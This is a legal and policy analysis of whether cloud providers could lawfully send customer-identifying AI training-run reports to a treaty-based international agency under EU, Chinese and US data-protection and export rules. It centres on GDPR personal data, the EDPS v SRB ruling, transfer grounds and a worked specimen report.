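# Sending cloud providers' AI training reports to an international agency: data-protection and data-export law in the EU, China and the United States

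## Compute reports, the proposed agency and the laws between them

In a compute report, a company that rents out computing power tells an authority who used that power for a large AI training run and how much they used. A training run is the computation that builds an AI model from data. For the largest models, it can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months, and many developers rent those chips from cloud companies and data-centre operators (compute providers). Under several proposals for governing advanced AI, providers would send these reports to an international agency that states would create by treaty, so that governments could check that nobody was secretly training a very powerful model.

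No such agency exists, and there is no public sign of negotiations to create one. If states created one, the reports would have to cross borders, and the EU, China and the United States all restrict the export of some of the information in them. Legislators wrote these restrictions for other purposes, chiefly to address privacy, espionage and foreign litigation. No court or regulator is known to have ruled on a compute report, so any account of how these laws would apply to one is much less certain than their wording.

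### What the agency would do with the reports

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. National regulators would first require developers to give notice before a frontier training run (one larger than any so far), and auditors of the largest data centres would receive continuing, detailed usage reports. The international agency would then align the national regimes and monitor compliance. It would try out audits and inspections of data centres only in the last of five phases. To give states a reason to join, Belfield adds a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country without an agency-certified regime could not import advanced chips.

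The usage reports in this plan are anonymous and go first to auditors within the national system. In one technique, which Belfield takes from earlier work, the auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about what it is computing. A report that names the customer and goes abroad is much more intrusive, and that difference causes much of the legal trouble.

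Customers' names are still useful because a customer can split a training run. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, surveys 20 technical mechanisms for overseeing computing power and points out that if one provider turns a customer away, the customer can spread the work over several providers or countries. Suppose regulators in three countries each look only at runs above 10²⁶ operations (an operation is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or multiplication), and a developer divides a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ equally among the three. Each regulator sees 5 × 10²⁵ and has no reason to act. Only someone who can tell that the customer is the same in all three countries can add up the figures. An international recipient could do this, but a national one could do it only if the national regulators shared their files.

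Cloud providers are the obvious source because they already keep most of the records. They log the type of chip, the number of chip-hours, the network layout and the power draw for billing, service planning and fraud detection. Ansari rates this layer of information as deployable now. Software can also distinguish AI training from other work by its pattern of power and network use, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests. Those tests assumed cooperative customers, however, and nobody has systematically tried the method on customers who disguise their workloads. A developer that owns its data centre has no provider to report on it, so a system of provider reports would miss some of the largest companies unless it also required them to report on themselves.

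Meters built into the chips, which several treaty proposals rely on, would need between 18 months and four years of development and then about four more years to spread widely enough, according to estimates collected in Ansari's survey. Ansari also describes the international proposals as a group as being at the conceptual or early negotiating stage, including a scheme for pausing large computations worldwide and a conditional treaty with mutual verification. An agency that opened in the next few years would therefore depend heavily on forms that providers fill in from their own records.

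### The state of international talks

Governments have so far discussed something narrower. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Bessent presented it as a channel for communication, not as anything like a treaty (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), and the American side kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

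China accepted within the week. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported on 26 September that the two governments had agreed, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The dialogue was due to meet in November.

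It is unclear whether the US-China AI dialogue met in November as planned. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, as of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. A week later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the dialogue should take up next, still gave November as the date, and there is no known report of a session since. Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should start without a human taking part in the decision, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

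None of this covers training runs or cloud customers. One government sends another an incident alert after something has gone wrong, whereas companies file compute reports routinely. The two also differ considerably in political terms. CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026) reports that Trump vowed in a speech in Shenzhen to block any "globalist regulation" of AI, and it would be hard to describe an agency that collects reports on American cloud customers as anything other than that.

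### National duties to identify customers and report runs

The United States came closest to a domestic version of the compute report, but then gave it up. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above a threshold of computing power and owners of very large computing clusters to report those clusters. It also directed the Commerce Department to write rules for infrastructure-as-a-service providers, the companies that rent out computing power, storage and networking. The department's draft, published in January 2024, would have required US providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control a company), and to keep on file a name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. Providers would also have had to tell the department when a foreign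 customer's transaction could lead to the training of a large AI model usable for malicious cyber activity.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and there is no public record of a final version of the draft rule. The customer checks also rested on a January 2021 order, so they kept some legal basis after the revocation. Ansari writes that Executive Order 14110 showed reporting by cloud providers to be operationally feasible. That seems too generous. If the provider rule stayed a draft, it has never been tested in practice, and the episode showed only that a government could specify such a duty in some detail.

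Since then American customer checks have come back through export control, the licensing of sensitive goods and technology that leave the country. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) of 15 January concerns licences to ship certain AI chips to China and Macau. The applicant must show that the recipient will screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. It must also list the remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other named places, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there. Where the recipient rents out computing power, it takes on further commitments, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains, among them a limit on handing over models trained on the chips to users whom the licence does not disclose. (BIS is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls.)

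The newest duty comes from an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS had previously held that renting out computing capacity over a network fell entirely outside export control, a position it took in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rule narrows that exemption considerably. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the limits on American technology by renting it in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters, or whose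 ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

To comply, a provider must find out who ultimately owns its customers. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that overseas data centres serving companies in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba are also explicitly required to identify their end users. A separate bill to extend export controls to remote access has passed the House of Representatives but is not law.

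In the EU, the developer has the duty to report. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must then notify the European Commission. A German company that only rents out the chips has no duty under the Act to report its customers' runs. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to collect real identities from the users of certain services, but it does not require anyone to report training runs. Belfield notes that a draft for a national AI law in China does include a compute threshold.

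All of these duties are to report to a government or the Commission, not to an international body. A duty to report to Washington or Brussels does not by itself permit a provider to send the same report to an international agency. The American rules may also make China warier of such an agency. They let the US government obtain information about Chinese companies' rented computing so that it can cut those companies off, and Chinese officials would probably notice the similarity if the agency's form had the same fields.

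### A specimen report

The specimen form below makes it easier to test how the laws apply. Part A covers identity and closely follows the customer details in the American draft of January 2024. Part B describes the training run.

| Field | Where the provider gets it |
|---|---|
| **Part A: identity** | |
| Customer's legal name, registration number, address | Contract and company register |
| Beneficial owners | Customer's declaration, company register |
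| Named contact, with email and phone | Customer account |
| Payment reference | Billing system |
| Login IP addresses | Access logs |
| **Part B: run** | |
| Site of the data centre | Provider's own records |
| Chip type and number (50,000 chips) | Allocation records |
| Dates (90 days) | Allocation records |
| Estimated operations (1.6 × 10²⁶) | Calculation |
| Workload type | Power and network patterns, or customer's statement |
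| Stated purpose | Customer's statement |

The estimated number of operations is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the run achieves in practice (its utilisation) and the length of the run. In the specimen, each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and utilisation is 40%.

- Peak speed of all chips: 50,000 × 10¹⁵ = 5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second
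- Speed in practice: 5 × 10¹⁹ × 0.40 = 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second
- Length of the run: 90 days × 86,400 seconds = 7,776,000 seconds
- Total: 2 × 10¹⁹ × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.56 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 1.6 × 10²⁶

A provider knows three of these four quantities well. Its invoice will show 50,000 × 24 × 90 = 108 million chip-hours, which at full speed would come to 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations. The fourth, utilisation, is harder to know because it depends on how well the customer's software keeps the chips busy. It also determines which side of a threshold the run falls on. Below about 26% utilisation, the same invoice would correspond to fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The provider must either measure utilisation or ask the customer, and if it asks, the figure in Part B comes from the party the agency wants to check.

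| Threshold | Specimen run | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: 10²⁵ operations | About 16 times the threshold | In force; binds the developer |
| US Executive Order 14110, training run: 10²⁶ operations | About 1.6 times the threshold | No longer in force since January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110, computing cluster: 10²⁰ operations per second | Half the threshold | No longer in force since January 2025 |
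| US remote-access rule: 12,000,000 units of total processing performance | About 67 times the threshold | In force since 19 November 2026; concerns customers tied to China and other listed countries |

Comparing the specimen chips with the last row requires converting their speed to total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. If the specimen chips reach their 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, each scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. At that score, 750 chips reach the American threshold, and the specimen customer rents 50,000. If the customer were a Chinese company using American chips in Germany, those chips would probably need a US licence regardless of what happened to the compute report.

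Providers in Germany, China and the United States file this same form 200 times a year in each country, and each form names five people, such as the contact and four beneficial owners. That makes 600 reports and up to 3,000 names a year, 1,000 from each country. The number of individuals will be lower because the same people will recur. The assumed volume is high, since 200 runs of this size would keep about 2.5 million chips busy all year in each country, and Belfield expected frontier rules to concern only five to ten big companies worldwide. However, a real agency might well set a lower threshold or ask for updates during a run. A high number is also safer to test, because some of China's rules on exporting personal data depend on how many people's data leave the country.

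### Three kinds of legal barrier

One set of laws puts conditions on exporting personal data, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines as information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. In the specimen, these conditions apply mainly to Part A, where the contact's email address is clearly personal data but a company's registration number usually is not. The GDPR allows a transfer, which means making personal data available to a recipient outside the EU or to an international organisation, only on grounds that it lists. The agency would count as an international organisation, which is a body under public international law, usually created by agreement between states. China's Personal Information Protection Law has its own list of routes for export. Under these laws, a provider may export personal data once it has met the conditions, some of which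 it can meet on its own.

Under the GDPR, a company's duties depend on its role. A controller decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf and under its instructions. A compute provider is commonly a processor for what its customers store and run on its machines, and a controller for its own customer account and billing records. Most of Part A comes from those records.

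Security review protects the state rather than the individual. China requires certain data to pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China before leaving the country, and the relevant category, "important data", need not concern any individual. Part B is the half of the form exposed to this kind of review, because the location and purpose of a site with 50,000 advanced chips could interest a foreign military planner even with every name removed. A provider that removes Part A to satisfy privacy law may therefore be no better off under security review. The nearest American counterpart is the Data Security Program, a set of Justice Department rules that limits the access that named countries, and people and companies tied to them, have to Americans' sensitive data and to government-related data.

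The remaining barrier is the blocking provision, a law that forbids giving data to foreign authorities without the home government's approval. Whether such a law applies depends more on who requests the data than on what the report contains. China's Data Security Law bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies unless the competent Chinese authority approves, and it makes no exception for harmless data. Under the GDPR's milder rule, an order from a foreign court or administrative authority to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, though the provider may still rely on one of the Regulation's other grounds for transfer. It is unclear whether an agency to which China belonged would count as a foreign law-enforcement body, and the answer may depend on the powers its treaty gives it. An agency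 that only receives and compares reports looks less like a law-enforcement body than one that can order a provider to shut down a training run.

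## Which parts of a report are personal data under EU law

A German provider filling in the specimen form needs to know which fields the GDPR's export conditions cover. Those conditions apply to personal data, which Article 4 defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person is identifiable if somebody can work out who they are, directly or indirectly, from details such as a name, an identification number, location data or an online identifier.

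The most important recent interpretation of this definition is the Court of Justice of the EU's judgment in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*, 2025). The case concerned a separate regulation that binds the EU's own institutions, but that regulation's definition is essentially identical to the GDPR's, and the Court requires the same interpretation of both.

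### The definition piece by piece

"Any information" includes opinions as well as facts, so a chip count or a payment reference can be personal data if it meets the other parts of the definition.

Information relates to a person when its content, purpose or effect links it to them, and any one of these is enough. The content of a figure for how many chips a company rented is about the company, but the figure could also relate to the company's chief engineer if the agency used it to investigate her or if it led a government to refuse her a visa. If the form names a contact, the chip count remains information about the company, but the fact that the contact handles the account for such a large training run is information about that person.

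Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that the holder of the data, or another person, is reasonably likely to use to identify them. Cost, time and available technology all count. The Court disregards a means of identification if the risk is insignificant in practice, because the law prohibits identification or because it would take disproportionate effort.

A natural person is a human being, not a company or other legal person. Recital 14, in the GDPR's preamble, excludes information about legal persons, including their names and contact details, so most of the specimen form falls outside the GDPR when the customer is an ordinary company.

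| Field | Personal data for the provider? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's legal name, registration number, address | Usually not | A sole trader, or a company name that identifies its owner |
| Beneficial owners | Yes | Nothing, since they are always people |
| Named contact, with email and phone | Yes | A shared mailbox with no name attached |
| Payment reference | Usually not | A card or account in an individual's name |
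| Login IP addresses | Usually yes | Addresses that no log connects to a user |
| Site, chips, dates, operations, workload type | Usually not | A customer who is an individual |
| Stated purpose | Usually not | Wording that points to one researcher |

A box for the provider's comments would add personal data about the employees who write them. In EDPS v SRB the Court held that a personal opinion is necessarily linked to the person who holds it. It relied on an earlier case about a professional examination, in which the examiner's comments related to the examiner as well as to the candidate. If a provider's employee writes that she suspects a customer of disguising its workload, her remark is also information about her if someone can tell who wrote it.

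### Customers who are individuals, or nearly so

A sole trader runs a business without forming a company, so the business has no separate legal personality and information about it is information about the trader. The business name, the address and even the chip count are therefore personal data. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the specimen run would cost about $216 million, more than almost any sole trader could afford. Reports about sole traders would become a realistic possibility if the agency set a much lower threshold.

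A company named after its owner is harder to classify. An example is a customer called Anna Keller AI GmbH, a German limited company owned entirely by Anna Keller. Recital 14 makes no exception for such companies. However, in *Volker und Markus Schecke*, a 2010 case about publishing the names of farm-subsidy recipients, the Court held that a legal person can rely on the right to data protection insofar as its official title identifies natural persons. The Court decided that case under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, before the GDPR existed, so it is unclear how far the ruling limits the recital. A cautious provider would treat the name as personal data. This adds little work, because the form already lists Keller as a beneficial owner. The classification would matter only if the provider left out the owners and contacts.

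A report can also identify someone without naming them. Suppose a university rents the chips and states that the purpose is to model Arctic sea ice, and its website shows that one professor leads that work. The Court of Justice of the EU considered a similar problem in *OC v Commission* (2024), which concerned an EU body's press release about an unnamed person. It asked whether readers could reasonably identify that person by combining the press release with information on the internet, as it recalled in *EDPS v SRB*. The professor is probably identifiable under that test, and the size and dates of the run relate to her because they describe her work. A report on a run to which several hundred engineers contribute would usually not identify any one of them.

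### IP addresses and the Breyer ruling

An IP address is a number that identifies a connection to the internet. Many internet providers change a household's address from time to time, and a website's operator cannot identify a visitor from such a "dynamic" address alone. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, sued the German federal government for storing the IP addresses of visitors to its websites.

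In *Breyer* (2016), the EU Court of Justice held that website visitors' dynamic IP addresses could be personal data for the website's operator, even though only the internet access company knew the subscriber's name. This was because the operator had legal means of obtaining the name from someone else, for example by going to the authorities after a cyberattack. According to the law firm White & Case (2026), this broad reading obliged companies to treat large quantities of information as personal data.

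Login addresses are more clearly personal data for a compute provider than they were for the German government in *Breyer*, because the provider's own logs show which user account logged in from each address. If the provider sends the agency only the addresses, whether they are personal data for the agency depends on who would help it identify the users. If its member states would order an internet access company to name a subscriber on request, the agency would have the kind of legal means at issue in *Breyer*. An address shared by hundreds of people in an office may identify only their employer, but a researcher who logs in from home is easier to trace.

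### The facts of EDPS v SRB

In *Breyer*, an organisation lacked the identifying information but could get it from someone else. *EDPS v SRB* concerned pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and only someone with a separate key can reverse them. Only the sender had the key, not the recipient, as would happen if a provider sent the agency coded reports.

In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took over the Spanish bank Banco Popular and transferred its shares to a buyer. The accounting firm Deloitte then assessed whether the bank's shareholders and creditors would have done better in ordinary insolvency proceedings. The SRB invited the shareholders and creditors to comment before it decided on compensation. They registered with proof of their identity and holdings, and later answered seven questions on an online form.

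The SRB kept these two sets of data apart. Each comment carried a randomly generated 33-digit code, and the staff who processed the comments could not tell who had written them. The SRB received 23,822 comments from 2,855 participants and sent 1,104 of them, all about Deloitte's valuation, to Deloitte through a secure server. It had removed duplicates, so Deloitte could not tell whether one participant or several had made a particular comment. Deloitte received the codes but never had access to the registration database, and only the SRB could link the two.

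Several participants complained that the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, agreed and reprimanded the SRB. In a revised decision in November 2020, he again found an infringement but took no corrective measures because of the SRB's safeguards. The SRB challenged that decision before the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, which annulled it in April 2023. The EDPS appealed to the Court of Justice.

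| Issue | EDPS | General Court, 2023 | Court of Justice, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the comments relate to their authors? | Yes, they express personal views | The EDPS had to examine their content, purpose and effect | Yes, an opinion is necessarily linked to its author |
| Are coded data always personal data? | Yes, if a key exists | No | No, it depends on who can identify the person |
| Whose ability to identify people matters for the duty to inform them? | The SRB's | Deloitte's | The SRB's, when it collects the data |

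The Court's answer on coded data matters most for compute reports. The comments remained personal data for the SRB because it could link them to the people who wrote them. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, but only if it could neither undo the coding nor identify those people in another way, such as by cross-checking the comments against other information. The Court reasoned that the test of reasonably likely means would have no practical effect if the existence of a key made coded data personal for everyone. An organisation that cannot identify the people concerned also cannot carry out some duties, such as informing them.

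The Court did not need to decide whether Deloitte met these conditions, and did not do so, because the SRB had to tell participants about possible recipients when it collected their data, before it sent anything to Deloitte. The Court set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the case back for a decision on the SRB's remaining argument, about the right to good administration. EDPS v SRB is therefore authority that coded data can be non-personal for a recipient, but it is not an example of a court finding that they were.

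### Coded reports in the agency's hands

If the German provider replaces the names of the customer, the contact and the four beneficial owners with codes and keeps the key, the codes for people remain personal data for the provider, as the comments did for the SRB. Whether they are also personal data for the agency is harder to settle, because its work would be very different from Deloitte's. Deloitte assessed comments and had no reason to learn who wrote them, whereas the agency would compare reports from many providers to find split training runs, which is a form of cross-checking.

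Part B would often identify the customer. Few companies can rent 50,000 advanced chips for 90 days, and the site and dates would shorten the list further. Once the agency knows the company, it may be able to find the owners in a company register, especially if a member state gives it access. The contact is harder to identify because several hundred employees may have suitable jobs. The code for an owner could therefore be personal data for the agency even if the code for the contact in the same report is not.

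The agency's legal powers also matter. If its treaty allowed it to demand the key whenever it suspected a hidden training run, it would have a legal means of identifying everyone on the form, much like the website operator in *Breyer*. A binding prohibition on identifying people would make the form's contents less likely to count as personal data, unless the agency could easily get round it in practice.

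### Whether the transfer rules still bind the provider

Even if the agency cannot identify anyone, the provider may still need one of the GDPR's grounds for transfer. EDPS v SRB does not settle this, because the case was about the duty to inform people, not sending data abroad.

The argument for applying the transfer rules is that the coded data are personal data in the provider's hands, and the provider processes them by sending them. Article 44 of the GDPR covers the transfer of personal data "undergoing processing", which describes the provider's records whether or not the agency can identify anyone from them. The Court also held that the SRB's duty to inform participants did not depend on whether Deloitte could identify them.

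However, the Court tied the duty to inform to the moment of collection, so its reasoning does not automatically extend to a rule about what happens later. It also said that the relevant perspective depends on the circumstances of the processing in each case. The transfer rules exist to protect people once their data have left the EU, so they arguably serve little purpose if the recipient cannot connect the data to anyone.

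The parties to EDPS v SRB disagreed along similar lines. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data-protection authorities, supported the EDPS and warned that the General Court's approach could let organisations share coded data, publish them and send them outside the EU without restriction. The SRB, supported by the European Commission, argued for assessing identifiability separately for each organisation that handles the data.

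The Court of Justice of the EU rejected the EDPS's view that coded data are always personal, but partly met the Board's concern. If one cannot rule out that a later recipient has reasonable means of identifying people, the data are personal both when they are transferred to that recipient and when the recipient uses them. Drawing on an earlier case about vehicle data, the Court added that such data are also indirectly personal for the organisation that makes them available.

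The argument for binding the provider seems stronger, mainly because of Article 44's wording. Under either view, though, the transfer rules apply to the beneficial owners' data if the agency can identify them. The narrower view could therefore help a provider only if the agency could identify nobody from the report, and the provider would have to be able to show this.

### The Digital Omnibus

EU legislators are now arguing about how much of EDPS v SRB to write into the GDPR. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to EU digital laws. The proposal would change Article 4 of the GDPR so that information is not personal data for an organisation that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, includes both the Commission's explanation of this change and its own alternative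 in *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating mandate of 22 June. According to the Commission's text, if the information is passed to someone who can identify the person, it becomes personal data only for that recipient.

The EDPB and the EDPS objected in a joint opinion. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that they wanted a definition of what personal data is, rather than what it is not. They also opposed letting the Commission decide, through implementing rules, which data stop being personal after coding. In *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note of 11 June, the presidency of the Council of the EU also argued against a definition based on each organisation's capabilities, because it would fragment the GDPR and make supervision considerably more complex. The presidency therefore left Article 4 unchanged and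 proposed a new Article 29a, which would confirm that coding can prevent recipients from identifying people. The EDPB would then explain when coding does this.

Under both the Commission's text and the Council of the EU's June draft, coded reports would remain personal data for a provider that keeps the key, since it can identify the people concerned. The two texts would lead to different results if a national regulator collected coded reports without the keys and forwarded them to an agency that could identify the owners. Under the Commission's approach, the data would be personal for the agency but not for the regulator, so the regulator would arguably need no legal ground for the transfer. The Council's draft treats such data as personal for both the sender and the recipient, so the regulator would need a legal ground.

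The member states took months to agree. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a statement by the industry association AAVIT, reports that the Council dropped the item from its agenda at the end of June after Germany and seven other states asked for more time. In August, Germany and Sweden still wanted the definition to exclude information from which an organisation could not identify anyone, while Portugal wanted no change to it, according to Tar's *Trio of EU countries differ over personal data definition in Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Council adopted its position on 21 October. The position keeps the existing definition and adds a provision on pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the package.

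Outside critics disagreed about the Council's approach. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital-rights network EDRi welcomed the removal of the new definition from an early draft. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objected that the Council was moving substance from the law into its recitals and giving more interpretive power to regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary.

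The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Its industry and civil-liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal. The privacy campaign group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy for its *Ranking* (2026). Rudl reports that Parliament should settle its position in February 2027. Parliament, the Council and the Commission can begin negotiations only after that, so they will miss EU leaders' end-of-2026 deadline. Until a new law takes effect, providers must work with the current definition of personal data as the Court interpreted it in EDPS v SRB.

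## Finding a legal ground to send data from the EU to the agency

If the German provider sends the specimen form with the names of the contact and the four beneficial owners on it, it must pass two separate tests under the GDPR. The EDPB's *Guidelines 2/2020 on articles 46 (2) (a) and 46 (3) (b)* (2020) describe these as two steps. The provider needs a lawful basis under Article 6 for disclosing the data at all. It also needs a ground for transfer under Chapter V (Articles 44 to 50), which covers sending data to other countries and to international organisations.

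### Whether sending the report is a transfer

Chapter V applies only to transfers, a word the GDPR does not define. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023) give three criteria, all of which must hold:

1. The GDPR applies to the sender (the exporter) for the processing in question.
2. The exporter discloses personal data to another controller or processor (the importer), or otherwise makes the data available to it.
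3. The importer is in a country outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), or is an international organisation.

The German provider meets the first criterion because it keeps its customer records in the course of its business in Germany. It meets the second because the agency would decide for itself how to use the reports, which makes the agency a separate controller. Keeping the records in Frankfurt and letting the agency's staff log in would not change this, since the EDPB counts remote access as making data available, even if the data only appear on a screen.

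The third criterion applies to an international organisation wherever its offices are. An agency in Vienna would be as much outside the EU's data-protection system as one in Geneva, because its immunities would keep EU regulators and courts from enforcing the GDPR against it.

One way to avoid a transfer would be for the contact to register herself on the agency's website, because people who hand over their own data are not exporters. This would not work for a provider that reports on other people.

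### A lawful basis under Article 6

Article 6 lists six lawful bases, and the natural one for a compulsory report is Article 6(1)(c), which lets a controller process data when necessary to comply with a legal obligation. But Article 6(3) requires the obligation to come from EU law or from the law of a member state to which the controller is subject, and that law must serve a public interest and be proportionate to its aim. The same restriction applies to Article 6(1)(e), which covers tasks in the public interest.

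Under Article 6(3), only European legislators can create the kind of legal obligation that provides a lawful basis under Article 6(1)(c), and the EU's courts can test their laws against fundamental rights. An American statute, a Chinese regulation or a resolution of the agency's governing board would not give the German provider that basis. If any legal obligation were enough, a foreign government could make it lawful to take data out of the EU simply by passing a law.

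A treaty could do so if the EU or Germany joined it. Treaties that the EU concludes bind its institutions and member states, and Germany brings treaties of this kind into its own law by statute. Hunton's *Data Transfers to Third Country Authorities*, a law firm's summary of the EDPB's guidance on foreign requests, confirms that an international agreement may supply both a lawful basis and a ground for transfer. The treaty would have to state clearly enough what a company must report, or Germany or the EU would have to pass a further law. At present the cloud provider has no such obligation to report, because the AI Act's duty to notify large models falls on developers.

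Without a legal obligation to report, the provider would probably rely on Article 6(1)(f), which allows processing for legitimate interests unless the interests of the people concerned override them. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), however, the EU Court of Justice held that a private company could not in principle treat sharing information with law-enforcement agencies as its own legitimate interest, because that aim was unrelated to its commercial activity. A compute provider might reply that it has a commercial reason to report. Under Belfield's plan, for example, countries without a certified reporting regime would lose access to advanced chips. That argument is plausible, but no court has tested it, and people named in the reports could object to the processing.

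Consent is a poor substitute because the contact is an employee who may not feel free to refuse, and anyone who consents can withdraw later. Performance of a contract does not fit as a legal basis either, because the provider's contract is with the customer company, not with its owners or staff.

The provider also collected these details for a different purpose, mainly to run and bill the customer's account. Under Article 6(4), it may use them for a new purpose if that purpose is compatible with the original one, or if the new use is based on an EU or national law that is necessary and proportionate to protect certain public interests. A reporting statute would settle both this question and that of lawful basis. The provider would still have to tell people that the agency may receive their data, normally when it collects the data, as *EDPS v SRB* illustrates.

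### An adequacy decision for the agency

The simplest ground in Chapter V is an adequacy decision under Article 45, in which the European Commission finds that a country or international organisation protects personal data essentially as well as the EU does. Companies and public bodies can then send data to that recipient without further authorisation. In 2025 the European Patent Office became the first international organisation to receive such a decision, and it noted that all earlier ones had been for countries.

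The European Patent Organisation (EPO), based in Munich, examines and grants European patents. Its 39 member states are the 27 EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and nine others, including Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. It receives personal data from inventors, applicants, lawyers and national patent offices, and adopted its current data-protection rules in June 2021. The Commission began the procedure for an adequacy decision on the EPO in March 2025, the EDPB gave its opinion in May, and the Commission adopted the decision on 15 July.

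According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1382* (2025), an organisation's system as a whole must deliver the required protection in practice, but it does not have to copy the GDPR. The Commission therefore examined the European Patent Office's (EPO's) written rules and how the EPO applied them. The EPO's definitions of personal data and processing are identical to the GDPR's, and its rules give people similar rights to see, correct and delete their data. Some of these rights are weaker in patent proceedings. For instance, an inventor cannot have a published application erased, because the EPO's founding treaty requires the application to stay public. The Commission accepted these limits as necessary for granting patents.

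#### Oversight and redress at the EPO

No outside regulator can supervise the EPO, so two internal bodies oversee its data protection. Its data protection officer, whom the EPO's president appoints for three to five years, audits departments and investigates possible breaches. The officer carried out three audits in 2023 and four in 2024. A data protection board of three outside experts reviews the officer's findings. Board members must not have worked for the EPO in the previous ten years, and the EPO can dismiss them only for serious cause. If the officer finds a breach and the board confirms the remedy, the EPO must carry out that remedy.

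Individual complaints work differently. Someone who thinks the EPO has misused their data first asks the responsible department to review the matter and can then complain to the board. The board gives a reasoned opinion, which may recommend compensation, but the EPO makes the final decision. If it departs from the opinion, it must explain why in writing.

The main weakness the EDPB identified in the complaints procedure was that the board's opinions were not binding. In its *Opinion 07/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025), the EDPB called binding powers for the oversight body a key factor in effective supervision and asked the Commission to ensure that the board had them when handling complaints. The Commission nevertheless adopted the decision without making the board's opinions on complaints binding.

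A complainant who rejects the EPO's final decision can go to binding arbitration or, if they work for the EPO, to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organisation. The Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration appoints the arbitrator, who must never have worked for either side. The EPO pays the arbitrator's fees, and the complainant can obtain compensation. The EDPB accepted arbitration in place of a court because it was independent, binding and affordable, and allowed for damages and sanctions. This is encouraging for a new agency, which would almost certainly insist on immunity from national courts too.

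#### Government access to the EPO's data

When the Commission assesses a country, it studies what that country's police and intelligence services can demand from companies. The EDPB explained that for an international organisation, the Commission assesses the organisation's own rules for handling governments' requests, including whether it can refuse them. The EPO has immunity but must also cooperate with its members' authorities. Its president weighs each request and may reject it. A member state's authority must show why it needs the data, and the EPO must find the disclosure necessary and proportionate.

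The EDPB questioned how the duty to cooperate fitted with the EPO's immunity, and pointed out that the rules on giving data to member states did not expressly require adequate protection in the receiving state. In its final decision, the Commission drew that requirement from guidance by the EPO's data protection officer. It also noted that every EPO member is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights and to Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data-protection treaty. The EPO had never received a request for law-enforcement or national-security purposes, so the rules had not been tested on one.

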